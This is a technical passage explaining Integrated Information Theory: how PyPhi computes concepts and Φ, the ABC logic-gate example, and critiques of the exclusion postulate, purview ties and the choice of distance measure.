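This procedure finds the concepts of one candidate set. Finding Φ (big phi), which measures how irreducible a set's concepts are together, takes far more computation. The analyst cuts the connections from one part of the set to the rest, in one direction only, and then searches for all the concepts again in the cut system. A set of ten elements has 1,022 such cuts. Together with the original search, this makes about 1.8 trillion cuts of mechanisms and purviews for causes, and the same number for effects. To find which set is a complex, the analyst must repeat the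 process for the other candidate sets, and a ten-element network has about a thousand.

Mayner and colleagues give PyPhi's worst-case running time as proportional to n × 53ⁿ for a system of n elements. They also timed it on rings of noisy majority gates, with each gate connected in both directions to its two neighbours. On a 32-core machine, a full analysis took about 1 second for three gates, 16 seconds for five, and 2.75 hours for seven.

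From five gates to seven, the running time grew by a factor of about 25 per gate. This growth is slower than the worst case, but at this rate a ring of nine would still take about ten weeks. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 elements and warn that running times depend heavily on the network. Their limit presumably applies to networks where PyPhi's shortcuts help more than they do for these rings.

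### Shortcuts that keep the exact answer

Some of PyPhi's shortcuts give the same values as an exhaustive search. One skips purviews whose connections to the mechanism fall into separate blocks, which it identifies from a table of connections supplied by the user. Without a table, PyPhi assumes that every element connects to every other, so the search is slower but the results are still correct. An incorrect table can produce wrong results.

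The wiring diagram doesn't show every case in which integrated information is zero. Gates B and C both receive a connection from A, but the past purview A is still reducible for the pair BC, which can only be found by calculating the repertoires.

A second shortcut also depends on wiring, but applies to whole candidate sets. A set is strongly connected if one can get from any element to any other by following the connections. If a set isn't strongly connected, some one-way cut severs no connections, so Φ is zero. PyPhi then drops the set from its search for complexes without finding its concepts, though the set may still have some.

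The third shortcut is to add up the distances for single elements, which is valid for effect repertoires but not in general for cause repertoires. The calculation time then grows only in proportion to the number of elements in the purview. This speeds up half of the distance calculations in an analysis.

PyPhi also stores intermediate results. For example, the cause repertoire of A over BC is the unpartitioned repertoire when A is the mechanism and BC the purview, and one factor of a partitioned repertoire when AB is the mechanism and ABC the purview. The software calculates it once and looks it up the second time.

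### Approximations

PyPhi offers two approximations that reduce the computation needed to calculate Φ. Neither changes the search for core causes and effects in the intact system.

The "cut one" approximation tests only the system cuts that separate a single element from the rest. A system of n elements has 2n such cuts, so for ten elements it tests 20 cuts instead of 1,022. A minimum over fewer cuts can't be lower than the true minimum, so the result is an upper bound on Φ. For the ring of seven majority gates, the approximation reduced the running time from 2.75 hours to 0.63. This speedup of slightly more than 4 times is modest, because adding one gate multiplies the running time by about 25.

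Cutting a system replaces some of its connections with noise, which can give a concept to a mechanism that had none in the intact system. The "no new concepts" approximation rechecks only the mechanisms that had concepts before the cut. Mayner and colleagues say that new concepts are rare in many types of systems, but the result isn't guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, compared both approximations with the exact Φ for 61,224 states of 2,032 random networks. Each network had three to six elements, joined by excitatory or inhibitory connections, and an element turned on if its weighted inputs added up to at least 1. Both approximations had correlations of about 0.999 with the exact Φ. The "cut one" values were on average about 2% too high, as expected from an upper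 bound.

Another approximation skips the search over candidate sets and assumes that the whole network is the complex. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact Φ. The correlation rose to 0.96 after removing elements that could not belong to any complex, such as those without inputs or without outputs.

These results are good, but the networks were small. In a network of three elements, every system cut separates one element from the other two, so "cut one" tests them all. With six elements, it still tests 12 of the 62 cuts. The correlations are therefore only weak evidence about networks of ten or more elements, where it would test a tiny fraction of the cuts. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the approximations only marginally increase the size of network that can be analysed, because the computation required still grows exponentially.

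They suggest that a version of "cut one" for mechanisms could save more computation, because one has to find the least damaging cut for every pair of mechanism and purview. In the examples from ABC above, detaching a single element of the mechanism or purview always achieves the minimum, which is encouraging, although a three-element circuit offers few alternatives. For a mechanism and purview of ten elements each, the method would test 20 cuts instead of 524,287.

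Nilsen and colleagues also examined measures that need much less computation and don't follow the steps of IIT 3.0. One counts the states that a network can reach from some other state. Its rank correlation with a network's highest Φ over all its states was 0.83, but this fell to 0.70 once they removed the many networks whose highest Φ was exactly 0 or 1. They consider such measures useful for comparing groups of networks but unreliable for individual ones. These measures also treat the network as a whole, so they can't replace a search for concepts, which has to identify core causes and core effects.

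### Upper bounds

An upper limit on φ can shorten the search, because you can skip any purview whose limit is below a value already found. For causes in IIT 3.0, φ can't exceed the distance from the unconstrained past, which with on-off elements is at most half the number of elements in the purview. A past purview with one element therefore has a φ of at most 1/2.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, derived limits for the measure that replaced the earth mover's distance in IIT 4.0. This measure compares the probability of one particular purview state before and after a cut, on a logarithmic scale. Cutting a connection from an on-off element means averaging over its two states, one of which is its actual state. The average can't be less than half of the original probability, so each cut connection lowers the log probability by at most one bit. Therefore,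 φ can't exceed the number of elements in the mechanism multiplied by the number in the purview.

A single mechanism can reach this limit, but the mechanisms of a system can't all do so at once. If one mechanism reaches it on the effect side, none of its subsets or supersets can reach their own limits over a purview that shares an element with the first mechanism's purview. A corresponding result holds for causes.

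Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also found that symmetry can make it unnecessary to test most partitions. They studied systems in which every mechanism of a certain size K determines the next state of its own elements with certainty. Finding the effect φ of such a mechanism requires testing only K/2 + 1 partitions, or six if it has ten elements. This result is exact, but it applies only to these systems and to the IIT 4.0 measure, so it doesn't provide a faster way to calculate φ for an arbitrary network in IIT 3.0.

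### What is feasible

The published limit for a complete and exact analysis is still about 10 to 12 elements. Nilsen and colleagues repeated this figure in 2019 and noted that researchers had studied systems of 20 to 30 elements using special assumptions. Faster hardware helps little, because in the worst case a computer has to be more than 50 times as fast to handle one more element in the same time. In 2024, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi still described exact calculations as infeasible for realistic systems. One obstacle they list is obtaining a TPM. A TPM for 40 on-off elements would have more than a trillion rows.

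Individual concepts can be much easier to find than complete lists of them, and PyPhi lets the user analyse selected mechanisms when the full calculation is out of reach. The wiring also narrows the search. If a past purview includes an element with no connection to the mechanism, cutting off that element makes no difference, so the purview has a φ of zero. Only the mechanism's inputs can therefore belong to its core cause, and only its targets can belong to its core effect. An element with five inputs has 31 past purviews to check, with 211 cuts in total, however large the rest of the candidate set is. If it also has few targets, and those targets have few inputs, its concept can be found exactly even in a very large network. A complete list is impossible for such a network because it must also cover the larger groups of elements, and a network of 100 elements already has more than 10³⁰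 candidate mechanisms.

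## What do a system's concepts form together?

All the concepts of a candidate set, with their φ values, make up its conceptual structure. According to IIT 3.0, whether a set is conscious depends on this structure, and a conscious set's experience is identical to it. For the circuit ABC in state 100, the structure has six concepts.

### The six concepts of ABC

The table entry for each core cause and core effect starts with its purview. The φ values come from PyPhi, and the purviews from the search described above.

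| Mechanism | Core cause | Core effect | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | BC: at least one was on | B: on with probability 1/2, up from 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B | AC: at least one was off | A: on with probability 1/2, down from 3/4 | 1/6 |
| C | AB: both were in the same state | AB: A on with probability 1/2, down from 3/4, and B off | 1/4 |
| AB | ABC: 010, 110, 001 or 011 | C: on | 1/4 |
| BC | AB: both off (2/3) or both on (1/3) | A: off | 1/3 |
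| ABC | ABC: 001 or 110 | AC: A off and C on | 1/2 |

Four of these twelve purviews tie with smaller ones, and they appear here because Oizumi and colleagues choose the largest purview in a tie.

The pair AB shows how a group can have a concept that its members lack. C is an XOR gate, so neither A nor B alone changes the probability that C will come on, but together they make it certain. The pair AC has no concept because, as shown earlier, it has no irreducible effect.

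### Concepts as points in a space

Oizumi and colleagues compare whole structures by representing each concept as a point in "concept space". This space has one axis for each possible past state of the candidate set and one for each possible future state, so ABC needs 8 + 8 = 16 axes. A concept's coordinate on each axis is the probability it assigns to that state. Elements outside the concept's purview take their unconstrained distribution.

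The concept of A, for example, has a coordinate of 0 on the past axes 000 and 100, where B and C were both off, and 1/6 on the other six. On the future axes, its coordinate is 3/16 for each state in which A is on and 1/16 for each state in which A is off. The future coordinates differ because A is an OR gate, which by default is more likely to be on than off.

A concept's φ is a weight attached to its point, not a coordinate. Oizumi and colleagues compare concepts to stars whose size is their φ, and a conceptual structure to a constellation. Their diagrams show only three past axes and three future axes, so each concept of ABC appears twice, although it is a single point in the full space.

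Distances in this space are not straight-line distances. Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, defines the distance D between two concepts q₁ and q₂ as the sum of two earth mover's distances:

D(q₁, q₂) = EMD(cause repertoires) + EMD(effect repertoires)

The reference point is the "null concept", which consists of the unconstrained past and future distributions and has a φ of zero. Conceptual information (CI) measures how far a whole structure is from this point:

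CI = Σ φ(q) × D(q, null concept)

CI is a sum over all the concepts in the candidate set, so it rises with the number of concepts, their φ values, and how much they constrain the system. A's core cause is at a distance of 1/3 from the unconstrained past, and its core effect is at a distance of 1/4 from the unconstrained future, for a total of 7/12. Multiplying this total by A's φ of 1/6 gives A's contribution to CI, which is 7/72.

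| Concept | φ | Distance from null concept | Contribution to CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 7/12 | 7/72 |
| B | 1/6 | 7/12 | 7/72 |
| C | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| BC | 1/3 | 5/4 | 5/12 |
| ABC | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The total is 19/9, or about 2.11, which is also PyPhi's value. Nearly half of it comes from the trio ABC.

A high CI does not make a set of elements a unit. Two unconnected copies of ABC, considered as one candidate set, would have twice the CI of a single copy but would still be two separate circuits.

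### Cutting the system

Φ (big phi) measures how much of a conceptual structure depends on the candidate set being connected as a whole. To find it, the analyst compares the structure before and after each one-way system cut described earlier.

The cuts go in one direction because IIT requires every part of a conscious set both to affect the rest and to be affected by it. Oizumi and colleagues give the example of an employee who transcribes recordings of a company's board meetings but cannot give the board feedback. The board affects the employee, so cutting the connections in both directions would make a difference. Cutting only those from the employee to the board would change nothing, so the employee isn't an integral part of the board.

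To compare the structures before and after a cut, IIT 3.0 extends the earth mover's distance from probabilities to concepts. The earth is now φ, and the distance that it moves is D. A cut can make a concept disappear, reduce its φ, or move it to another point in concept space. Any φ left over after accounting for the surviving concepts moves to the null concept. Φ is the cost of the least damaging cut:

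Φ = min over one-way cuts of EMD(structure before the cut, structure after the cut)

ABC has six one-way cuts. The least damaging one removes the connections from A and B to C, and it has the following effects on the concepts:

- C receives only noise, so it no longer has a cause within the system.
- BC and ABC become reducible, because C no longer contributes anything to their causes.
- AB loses its joint effect on C. B still affects A and A still affects B, but those are separate effects, so the pair is reducible too.
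- A and B keep their concepts unchanged, because their core causes and core effects use none of the severed connections.

Four of the six concepts therefore disappear. Moving their φ to the null concept gives a total distance of 1/4 + 1/4 + 5/12 + 1 = 23/12, so ABC has a Φ of about 1.92, as Mayner and colleagues find.

Cutting the connections from C to A and B removes the same four concepts, but the total is slightly higher because the cut also changes the concepts of A and B. A's state no longer depends on C, so A's past purview shrinks from BC to B. This moves a φ of 1/6 by a distance of 1/6, which adds 1/36. B's concept shifts by the same amount, bringing the total to 71/36, or about 1.97.

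### Which sets are complexes

A complex is a set of elements whose Φ is above zero and higher than the Φ of any overlapping set. A single element can't be a complex because it can't be divided into parts.

In the original six-element network, every set that includes D, E or F has a Φ of zero, because these elements lack two-way connections with the rest. That leaves ABC and its three pairs. To assess a pair, the analyst holds the third gate in its present state as a background condition.

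| Candidate set | Fixed background | What the gates then do | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | C off | A copies B, and B always turns off | 0 |
| AC | B off | A copies C, and C copies A | 1 |
| BC | A on | B copies C, and C does the opposite of B | 1 |
| ABC | none within ABC | OR, AND and XOR | 1.92 |

ABC has the highest Φ, so it is the complex. AC and BC would each be a complex if nothing with a higher Φ overlapped with them.

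A network can contain several complexes that don't overlap. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues placed ABC in a network of 12 elements and found that it was still the major complex, alongside two minor ones, DE and FG. Repeating the analysis in PyPhi without five elements that could not belong to any complex yields only ABC and FG (Φ ≈ 0.07). DE no longer qualifies because newer versions of PyPhi fix background elements only in their current states, whereas the 2014 analysis also fixed their past states. If IIT is right about consciousness, whether DE has an experience depends on which convention is correct.

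### The identity claim

IIT's central claim is that the conceptual structure of a complex is identical to an experience. According to Oizumi and colleagues, Φ is the quantity of the experience, or the level of consciousness, and the shape of the constellation of concepts is its quality. Each concept's core cause and core effect determine the part of that quality it contributes, and its φ is how much that part is present. Taken literally, this means that ABC is conscious in state 100, and that the trio's concept is three times as present in that experience as A's.

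Tononi identifies experience only with the structure of causes and effects that a system's elements specify, not with the elements themselves (here, the three gates), which an observer can manipulate and record. Two circuits made of different materials would therefore have the same experience if their conceptual structures were the same.

Kleiner and Tull formalise this part of the theory as a map that assigns each system a space of possible experiences, and each state of the system a point in that space. One could accept such a map and still reject the identity, for example by holding that experiences always accompany certain structures but are not those structures. Concepts are calculated the same way on either view.

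Tononi derives several predictions from the identity. For example, similar experiences should have similar conceptual structures, and sight and hearing should correspond to different clusters of concepts. He acknowledges that no one can yet calculate the conceptual structure of a human brain, so tests have been indirect. In the main tests, researchers stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse and recorded its electrical response. The response was widespread and varied when people were awake or dreaming, but local or stereotyped in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. These results fit IIT's account of the level of consciousness. They provide little evidence about whether each concept contributes a part of an experience, because the researchers did not measure any concepts.

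### Three small networks

Oizumi and colleagues compare three networks to show how the number and variety of concepts depend on a network's organisation.

One modular network has three COPY gates, which repeat their input, and three AND gates. Connections link all six elements directly or indirectly, and the whole network has a Φ above zero. However, three pairs, each with one COPY gate and one AND gate, have a higher Φ than the whole network. The network therefore splits into three complexes with two concepts each.

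The homogeneous network has five OR gates, each of which receives input from all five. It forms a single complex with low Φ. Since all the gates have the same inputs and outputs, they specify the same cause and the same effect, and their five concepts occupy a single point in concept space. Groups of gates add no further concepts, because when the gates are off, any one of them already implies that all five were off a moment ago, and when they are on, any one already ensures that all five will be on next.

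The specialised network has five majority gates, which turn on when most of their inputs are on. Each gate has only three inputs and three outputs, and no two gates have the same set. This network also forms a single complex with a high Φ. All of its 31 candidate mechanisms have concepts except the group of all five gates.

The specialised network has a richer structure than the homogeneous network despite having 15 connections rather than 25, so adding connections does not by itself produce more concepts. Oizumi and colleagues attribute the richer structure to specialisation, since each gate in the specialised network has its own combination of inputs and outputs.

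Their comparison changes the type of gate as well as the wiring, however, and both matter. Suppose five majority gates were all on and, like the OR gates, each received input from all five. Each gate that is on makes a majority at the next step more likely, until three of them guarantee it. Every gate, pair and trio would therefore have a concept, for a total of 25. But all the pairs would specify the same causes and effects as one another, and so would all the trios. Specialised wiring therefore matters most for the variety of concepts, while their number also depends heavily on what the gates compute.

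Oizumi and colleagues see possible parallels in the brain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, perhaps because it consists of small modules that work largely independently. In deep sleep, regions of the cortex interact in a stereotyped way, somewhat like the five OR gates. These parallels are suggestive, but drawing them means extrapolating from five or six gates to billions of neurons.

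### The same gate in different sets

A mechanism has a φ only relative to a candidate set. In ABC, gate A is on, which implies that at least one of B and C was on, and its φ is 1/6. In the smaller set AC, with B fixed at off, A simply copies C, and C copies A. A being on then implies that C was on and will be on next, and A's φ is 1/2. Both values are correct for the same gate in the same state.

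IIT nevertheless treats the two concepts differently. Tononi says that an observer can find many structures of causes and effects over overlapping sets of elements, and that all of them exist "extrinsically", for the observer. Only the structure of a complex exists "intrinsically", for the system itself. ABC is the complex here, so A's concept in ABC counts as part of an experience and its concept in AC does not, even though the concept in AC has three times the φ. This depends on the Φ of the sets, not the φ of the concepts. To show that a neuron or logic gate contributes to an experience under IIT, one must therefore show both that it has a concept in a candidate set and that no overlapping set has a higher Φ.

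## Why only one cause and one effect, and what happens when two tie?

In IIT 3.0, each mechanism adds at most one point to a conceptual structure because it can have only one cause and one effect. Many mechanisms have several irreducible candidates. In the circuit ABC, for example, the pair BC has an irreducible cause over the past purview AB and another over ABC, but only the one over AB counts. Under the exclusion postulate, which justifies this restriction, a mechanism has only one cause, the most irreducible one, and the same holds for effects.

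### A neuron with strong and weak inputs

Oizumi and colleagues defend the postulate with the example of a neuron that has two strong inputs, S1 and S2, and four weak ones. When it fires, one could call the strong synapses the cause, or the strong synapses plus some weak ones, or all six. One could also add stray glutamate receptors, then cosmic rays that affect the cell membrane. To stop this regress, they apply a causal version of Occam's razor, "causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity". They conclude that the cause must be a single set of synapses, not an average over all the candidates.

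They choose the set based on what it takes to exist. In their view, something exists only if it makes a difference, and the more difference it makes, the more it exists. A whole must also make a difference beyond that of its parts. So if only one cause can exist, it should be the one whose elimination by a partition makes the most difference to the neuron. In their example, this is the pair of strong synapses.

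Suppose, for illustration, that each strong input counts for 4, each weak input counts for 1, and the neuron fires if the total is at least 8. Then 18 of the 64 possible input states make it fire. Both strong inputs are on in 16 of these, and the other two combine one strong input with all four weak ones. If the neuron has just fired, the candidate causes include these:

| Past purview | Cause φ |
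|---|---|
| S1 alone, or S2 alone | 4/9 |
| S1 and S2 | 4/9 |
| S1, S2 and one weak input | 1/18 |
| All six inputs | 1/18 |

The six inputs together constrain the past more than the strong pair does, but cutting off one weak input changes very little, so the set of six has a low φ. This keeps IIT from counting every minor influence as part of the cause.

However, the strong pair only ties with each strong input alone. The pair is chosen because a further rule selects the largest of several tied purviews. Oizumi and colleagues state this rule in the caption to their neuron example, presumably because they needed it there too.

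### Does parsimony lead to a single cause?

The regress is limited because purviews contain only elements of the candidate set. Six inputs give 63 purviews, none of which includes cosmic rays. The integration postulate then removes every purview with a φ of zero. This leaves a finite list of irreducible causes, and the remaining question is why a mechanism can't have all of them.

In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019), Kyumin Moon, a philosopher at Seoul National University, argues that Occam's razor doesn't show that a mechanism has only one cause, because it only requires us to accept as few causes as possible, and that number may be two or more. IIT also allows overlapping causes when they belong to different mechanisms, such as C and BC in ABC, so the razor's phrase "beyond necessity" has to mean something more specific than "more than one".

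The step from one cause to the most irreducible cause also has a gap. If things that make more difference exist more, a less irreducible cause should still exist, but to a lesser degree. Moon tries to close this gap on IIT's behalf by arguing that the most irreducible cause already makes every difference the others would have made, so the others add none.

The pair BC is a counterexample. Its core cause, over AB, is that A and B were in the same state, probably off. BC's repertoire over ABC adds that if A and B were both on, C was off. The core cause doesn't include this constraint, so it can't be making that difference.

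A better defence of exclusion is that it prevents double counting. When gate A is on, B was probably on, C was probably on, and at least one of them was on. The last of these repertoires implies the other two, so counting all three as separate contributions to an experience would repeat the same constraint. This is a good reason not to add up every irreducible cause, but it doesn't support choosing the one with the highest φ. For BC, the repertoire over ABC implies the one over AB, so a rule against redundancy would keep ABC, whereas IIT keeps AB.

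### From a definite experience to a single cause

IIT's other support for the postulate is the axiom that an experience is definite, with nothing superimposed on it. Moon doubts that this axiom leads to a rule about individual mechanisms, because an experience could apparently be single and definite even if each of its mechanisms had several irreducible causes. He contrasts this with the information axiom, where it is hard to see how mechanisms that carry no information could contribute to an informative experience.

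He then offers his own argument for the postulate. Suppose a mechanism contributes to Mary's visual experience through two irreducible cause-effect repertoires, one producing red and one producing blue. If both contribute to the same experience, red and blue will overlap somewhere in her visual field, and the experience will be partly superposed. He argues that the two repertoires can't blend into a single purple, because in IIT integration happens among mechanisms and not within one. If the repertoires instead contribute to two experiences, those experiences will overlap, as in synaesthesia, because they share a physical basis. Either outcome would violate the axiom, so each mechanism must have only one repertoire.

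Neither half of the argument is convincing. The example of red and blue works because nothing looks red and blue all over at once. But a mechanism with two repertoires might contribute redness and triangularity, and a red triangle isn't a superposition of two experiences. As for shared physical bases, IIT itself lets gate A belong to the mechanisms A, AB and ABC, which contribute three different concepts to one experience, so sharing an element doesn't by itself make two contributions merge.

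A proponent could reply that an experience is identical to a conceptual structure, so the structure must be definite if the experience is. That is a fair inference, but a definite structure need not limit each mechanism to one cause. It could record the φ of every purview of every mechanism, so that BC would have a cause entry of 1/3 for AB and another of 1/6 for ABC, and still be just as precise as IIT's. The rule of one cause per mechanism is compatible with the axiom, but it is a further assumption.

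### A three-way tie

Even if one accepts the rule, it picks out a single cause only if one purview has a higher φ than all the others. Krohn and Ostwald showed that this fails in ABC, the theory's own example. They found that three past purviews of gate A share the highest cause φ:

| Past purview | What A's being on implies | Cause φ | Distance from the unconstrained past |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B was on with probability 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
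| C | C was on with probability 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| BC | At least one of B and C was on | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The purview BC constrains the past more than B or C alone does. But cutting either input changes the repertoire over BC by only 1/6, the same amount by which the repertoire over B or C alone differs from chance.

A's φ is 1/6 whichever purview one chooses, but its core cause and its supposed contribution to an experience depend on the choice. Krohn and Ostwald call this "quale underdetermination" (a quale is a quality of experience).

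The causes of B and AB and the effect of C also have three-way ties, so ABC in state 100 has 3⁴ = 81 possible conceptual structures, all with the same φ values.

The choice also affects Φ. The value of about 1.92 for ABC assumes the largest tied purviews. If one takes the smallest, and keeps the same choices after each cut where possible, Φ is 251/144, or about 1.74. The smaller purviews constrain the system less, so their concepts are closer to the null concept, and destroying them adds less to Φ. The least damaging cut now severs the connections into either A or B, depending on which of them one picks as C's core effect, rather than the connections into C.

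### Two gates with 83 values of Φ

In ABC, Φ stays well above zero under either rule. In a smaller circuit, the choice of rule can determine whether there is any integration. Suppose X is an AND gate and Y is an OR gate, each gate receives input from itself and the other, and both are off.

For each gate, the purviews X, Y and XY tie on both the cause side and the effect side. X has a cause φ of 1/6 and an effect φ of 1/4. For Y, these values are 1/2 and 1/4. The pair XY has no concept, because Y being off already implies that both gates were off, so X adds nothing. Choosing one of the three purviews separately for each gate's cause and effect again gives 81 possible structures.

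If each gate's core cause and core effect concern only that gate, neither concept depends on the connection from X to Y, so cutting that connection changes nothing and Φ is 0. If one takes the largest purviews instead, the least damaging cut is from Y to X, and Φ is 13/144, or about 0.09.

These are only two of the possibilities. Each of the two system cuts leaves nine possible structures, so there are 81 × 9 × 2 = 1,458 comparisons between an intact structure and a cut one, which yield 83 different values of Φ. Since some are zero and others are not, IIT 3.0 without a tie rule implies both that this circuit is conscious and that it isn't. A similar count for a three-element model of the cell cycle in fission yeast gives 244 values, from 0 to 0.83.

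### The largest or the smallest purview?

Oizumi and colleagues choose the largest tied purview because it specifies information about more elements for the same irreducibility. This preference is sensible but doesn't follow from the postulates, since exclusion selects the purview with the highest φ regardless of how many elements it contains.

Among tied sets, Krohn and Ostwald choose the smallest. Like Oizumi and colleagues, they appeal to Occam's razor, and they argue that a repertoire over B and C involves two causes where one would do. This argument depends on counting each element as a cause. Oizumi and colleagues define one cause as one probability distribution over one set of inputs, however many elements the set contains, so for them a repertoire over BC is a single cause. Parsimony could therefore support either rule, depending on what counts as one cause.

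Choosing the smallest purview often fails to break the tie. For gate A, it rules out BC but leaves B and C. Krohn and Ostwald suggest then preferring the element that appears more often in the core causes that have no ties. This selects B over C, but they acknowledge that it may not work in every case. In the circuit of X and Y, Φ can still be either 0 or about 0.18 under the smallest-purview rule, depending on whether each gate's cause and effect concern the gate itself or the other gate.

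Choosing the largest purview works better for gates with two inputs, because the purview that contains both inputs is usually among those tied. But it fails for three majority gates that each read all three gates, when all of them are off. Take any two of these gates as the mechanism:

- Over one past element, the pair's cause φ is 3/20.
- Over any two past elements, it is 1/6.
- Over all three, it is 0, because both gates specify the same repertoire and the second adds nothing to the first.

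The highest value is 1/6, and three purviews of the same size share it. Neither the largest nor the smallest purview is unique.

Moon notes that Tononi anticipated such cases in his 2012 account of the theory, where he proposed that only one of the tied purviews of equal size is realised at any given time, "although which one is indeterminate". On this proposal there is still only one cause, but the theory does not determine which one it is. PyPhi lets the user choose the largest or smallest purview, and when purviews of equal size tie, it takes the first one it calculated. The order in which a user lists the elements can therefore affect the result.

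### Calculating Φ from φ alone

Krohn and Ostwald also propose a way to make Φ independent of the choice. They define it as the difference between the sum of the concepts' φ values before and after the least damaging cut:

Φ = Σφ before the cut − Σφ after the cut

For ABC, this is 5/3 − 1/3 = 4/3. All 81 structures have the same φ values, so they all give this result. ABC remains the complex because the pairs AC and BC each have a Φ of 1 under the new definition.

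They argue that the level of consciousness should depend on how much a system integrates, not on what it integrates. Some meditative states, for example, seem to combine high awareness with little content. This is a reason to separate level from content, but it comes from observations about experience, not from the postulates. IIT 3.0's integration postulate concerns whether a cut changes the conceptual structure, but the new definition excludes any change that leaves the φ values the same.

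Cutting the connection from X to Y leaves the sum of their concepts' φ values at 5/12, so Φ is zero. Y no longer responds to X at all after the cut, but the sum doesn't reflect this change.

Some cuts create new concepts, so the sum can also rise, which would make Φ negative. PyPhi's documentation calls these "magic cuts". Krohn and Ostwald argue that such a cut clearly makes a large difference to the system, so it shouldn't count as the least damaging one. Excluding such cuts would require a new definition of the least damaging cut, which they leave for later work.

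Their definition gives each system one value of Φ but leaves the quality of the experience underdetermined. The sum is the same whether A's core cause is over B, C or BC, so we can't use it to tell which of these contributes to the experience.

### Discarding tied purviews

Moon proposes excluding all tied purviews. Suppose that two past purviews give a mechanism the same highest φ. Eliminating either one would make no difference to how irreducible the mechanism is, because the other would still give it the same φ. In IIT, what makes no difference doesn't exist, so neither purview is a real cause. One then moves to the next-highest φ and repeats the process until a single purview is left.

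This rule never selects two purviews, and Moon bases it on the same principle as the information postulate. However, it can leave a mechanism with no cause. In the circuit of X and Y, every purview of each gate is tied with another, so there is no untied purview to move down to. Neither gate has a concept, so Φ is zero and the circuit isn't conscious.

In the system ABC, the mechanisms A, B, C and AB would all lose their concepts, because all their untied purviews have a φ of zero. Only BC and ABC would keep theirs. Any AND or OR gate with two inputs would have no concept, because its inputs are interchangeable and always tie. It would be odd if a gate lost its causal role because two inputs affect it equally.

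The weak point is the inference from "eliminating either one changes nothing" to "neither makes a difference". If two people push a stalled car and each is strong enough to move it alone, removing either changes nothing, but that doesn't mean nobody moved the car. Moon recognises that tied purviews resemble this kind of overdetermination, where an event has more than one sufficient cause. The inputs in ABC also make a difference to A in the ordinary sense. If B is on and C is off, turning B off will turn A off.

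### Ties in IIT 4.0

IIT 4.0 still takes the maximum over purviews but defends exclusion with a principle of maximal existence, which holds that the candidate that exists is the one that exists the most. The principle makes explicit the step missing from the earlier argument, from existing less to not existing at all. It doesn't resolve ties by itself, because two candidates can exist to the same degree.

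Under the new definitions, states of the same purview can also tie. As Zaeemzadeh and Tononi present these definitions, one first finds the state of each purview to which the mechanism makes the most difference compared with chance. The core cause or effect is then the purview with the highest φ, in that state. When the OR gate A is on, for example, the past states 10, 01 and 11 of BC are equally probable, and they were also equally probable by chance, so A makes the same difference to all three.

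One could extend the principle of maximal existence to ties by choosing the purviews that give the whole system the highest Φ. Moon mentions such a "top down criterion" but leaves open whether to choose the highest or lowest value. Choosing the highest would make the circuit of X and Y conscious, since some of its structures have a Φ above zero.

This rule fits the principle better than counting elements does, but it has drawbacks. A mechanism's core cause would no longer depend only on its own repertoires, because a change elsewhere in the system could alter which purview gives the highest Φ. One would also have to compare every combination of tied purviews, which is already 81 structures for two gates. Several structures could also share the highest Φ. If they are mirror images, as can happen in a symmetric circuit, one might argue that they have the same shape and so are the same experience.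 If their shapes differ, the rule doesn't determine the quality of the experience.

### Would noise remove the problem?

Moon suggests that noise and spontaneous fluctuations might resolve ties in real systems. Exact ties come from exact symmetries, such as an OR gate that treats its two inputs identically, and no neuron has two perfectly matched synapses. This is probably the best reason to think ties are more of a problem for idealised circuits than for brains.

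But small differences can change a concept's content abruptly. Suppose gate A is slightly less reliable, so that C alone turns it on only 99% of the time. A's cause φ is then about 0.169 over B and about 0.166 over C and over BC, so B is the unique core cause. In the perfect circuit, under IIT 3.0's tie rule, A's concept specified that at least one of B and C was on. After a 1% change in one connection, it specifies that B was probably on, and C is no longer part of it. If B's connection were the slightly weaker one instead, the core cause would be C.

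In this example, A's φ changes by less than 0.003, but the distance of its core cause from the unconstrained past falls from 1/3 to about 1/6. Any rule that keeps only the maximum will produce such jumps when two candidates are close. A proponent of IIT could accept these jumps, along with the consequence that a tiny change in one synapse can abruptly change what a neuron contributes to an experience, even if the neuron's firing hardly changes.

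## Is the measure of irreducibility well chosen?

The postulates of IIT 3.0 require causes and effects to be irreducible, but they don't specify how to measure the difference a cut makes. Oizumi and colleagues chose the earth mover's distance (EMD). Other measures give different φ values, and some change a mechanism's core cause.

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that IIT can't leave the choice of measure open. If Φ is a fundamental physical quantity, like mass or charge, it should have a value for every physical system, and no rival formula should fit the axioms equally well. They find that IIT 3.0 falls short of this because it has no privileged way to measure distances and applies only to systems with a finite number of states and no memory.

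### Do the objections apply to concepts?

Barrett and Mediano direct their objections at Φ, but the formula they discuss compares a whole system's distribution over past states with the product of its parts' distributions. This is closer to φ for the group of all elements than to IIT 3.0's Φ, which compares entire conceptual structures. Krohn and Ostwald make the same point about a similar formula by the physicist Max Tegmark. The objections therefore concern φ at least as directly as Φ.

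The objection about distances is that the EMD is only one way to compare distributions, and that it requires a choice of distance between states. IIT 3.0 uses the Hamming distance for on-off elements. For elements with more states, one could add up the differences across elements, take the straight-line distance, or count only the largest difference. Barrett and Mediano see no reason within the theory to prefer one of these.

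This problem can also arise with on-off elements. If only the largest difference counts, any two different states are a distance of 1 apart. The cause φ of the pair BC over the past purview AB then falls from 1/3 to 1/6, while its φ over ABC stays at 1/6. The two purviews tie, so the rule that favours larger purviews makes ABC the core cause instead of AB.

The theory requires finitely many states because it uses a uniform distribution over past states, and no such distribution exists over an unbounded range. A neuron's membrane potential, for example, has no precise limits. If the potential is the neuron's state, the neuron has no cause repertoire, so one can't ask whether it has a concept.

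One could divide the voltage into levels, but the result may depend on how many levels there are. If one element perfectly copies another that has k equally likely levels, its state removes log₂ k bits of uncertainty about the other's state. That is 1 bit for two levels and 10 bits for 1,024, and it grows without limit as k increases. Noise would presumably limit this growth in a real neuron, but Barrett and Mediano point out that someone would have to prove that the values stay bounded.

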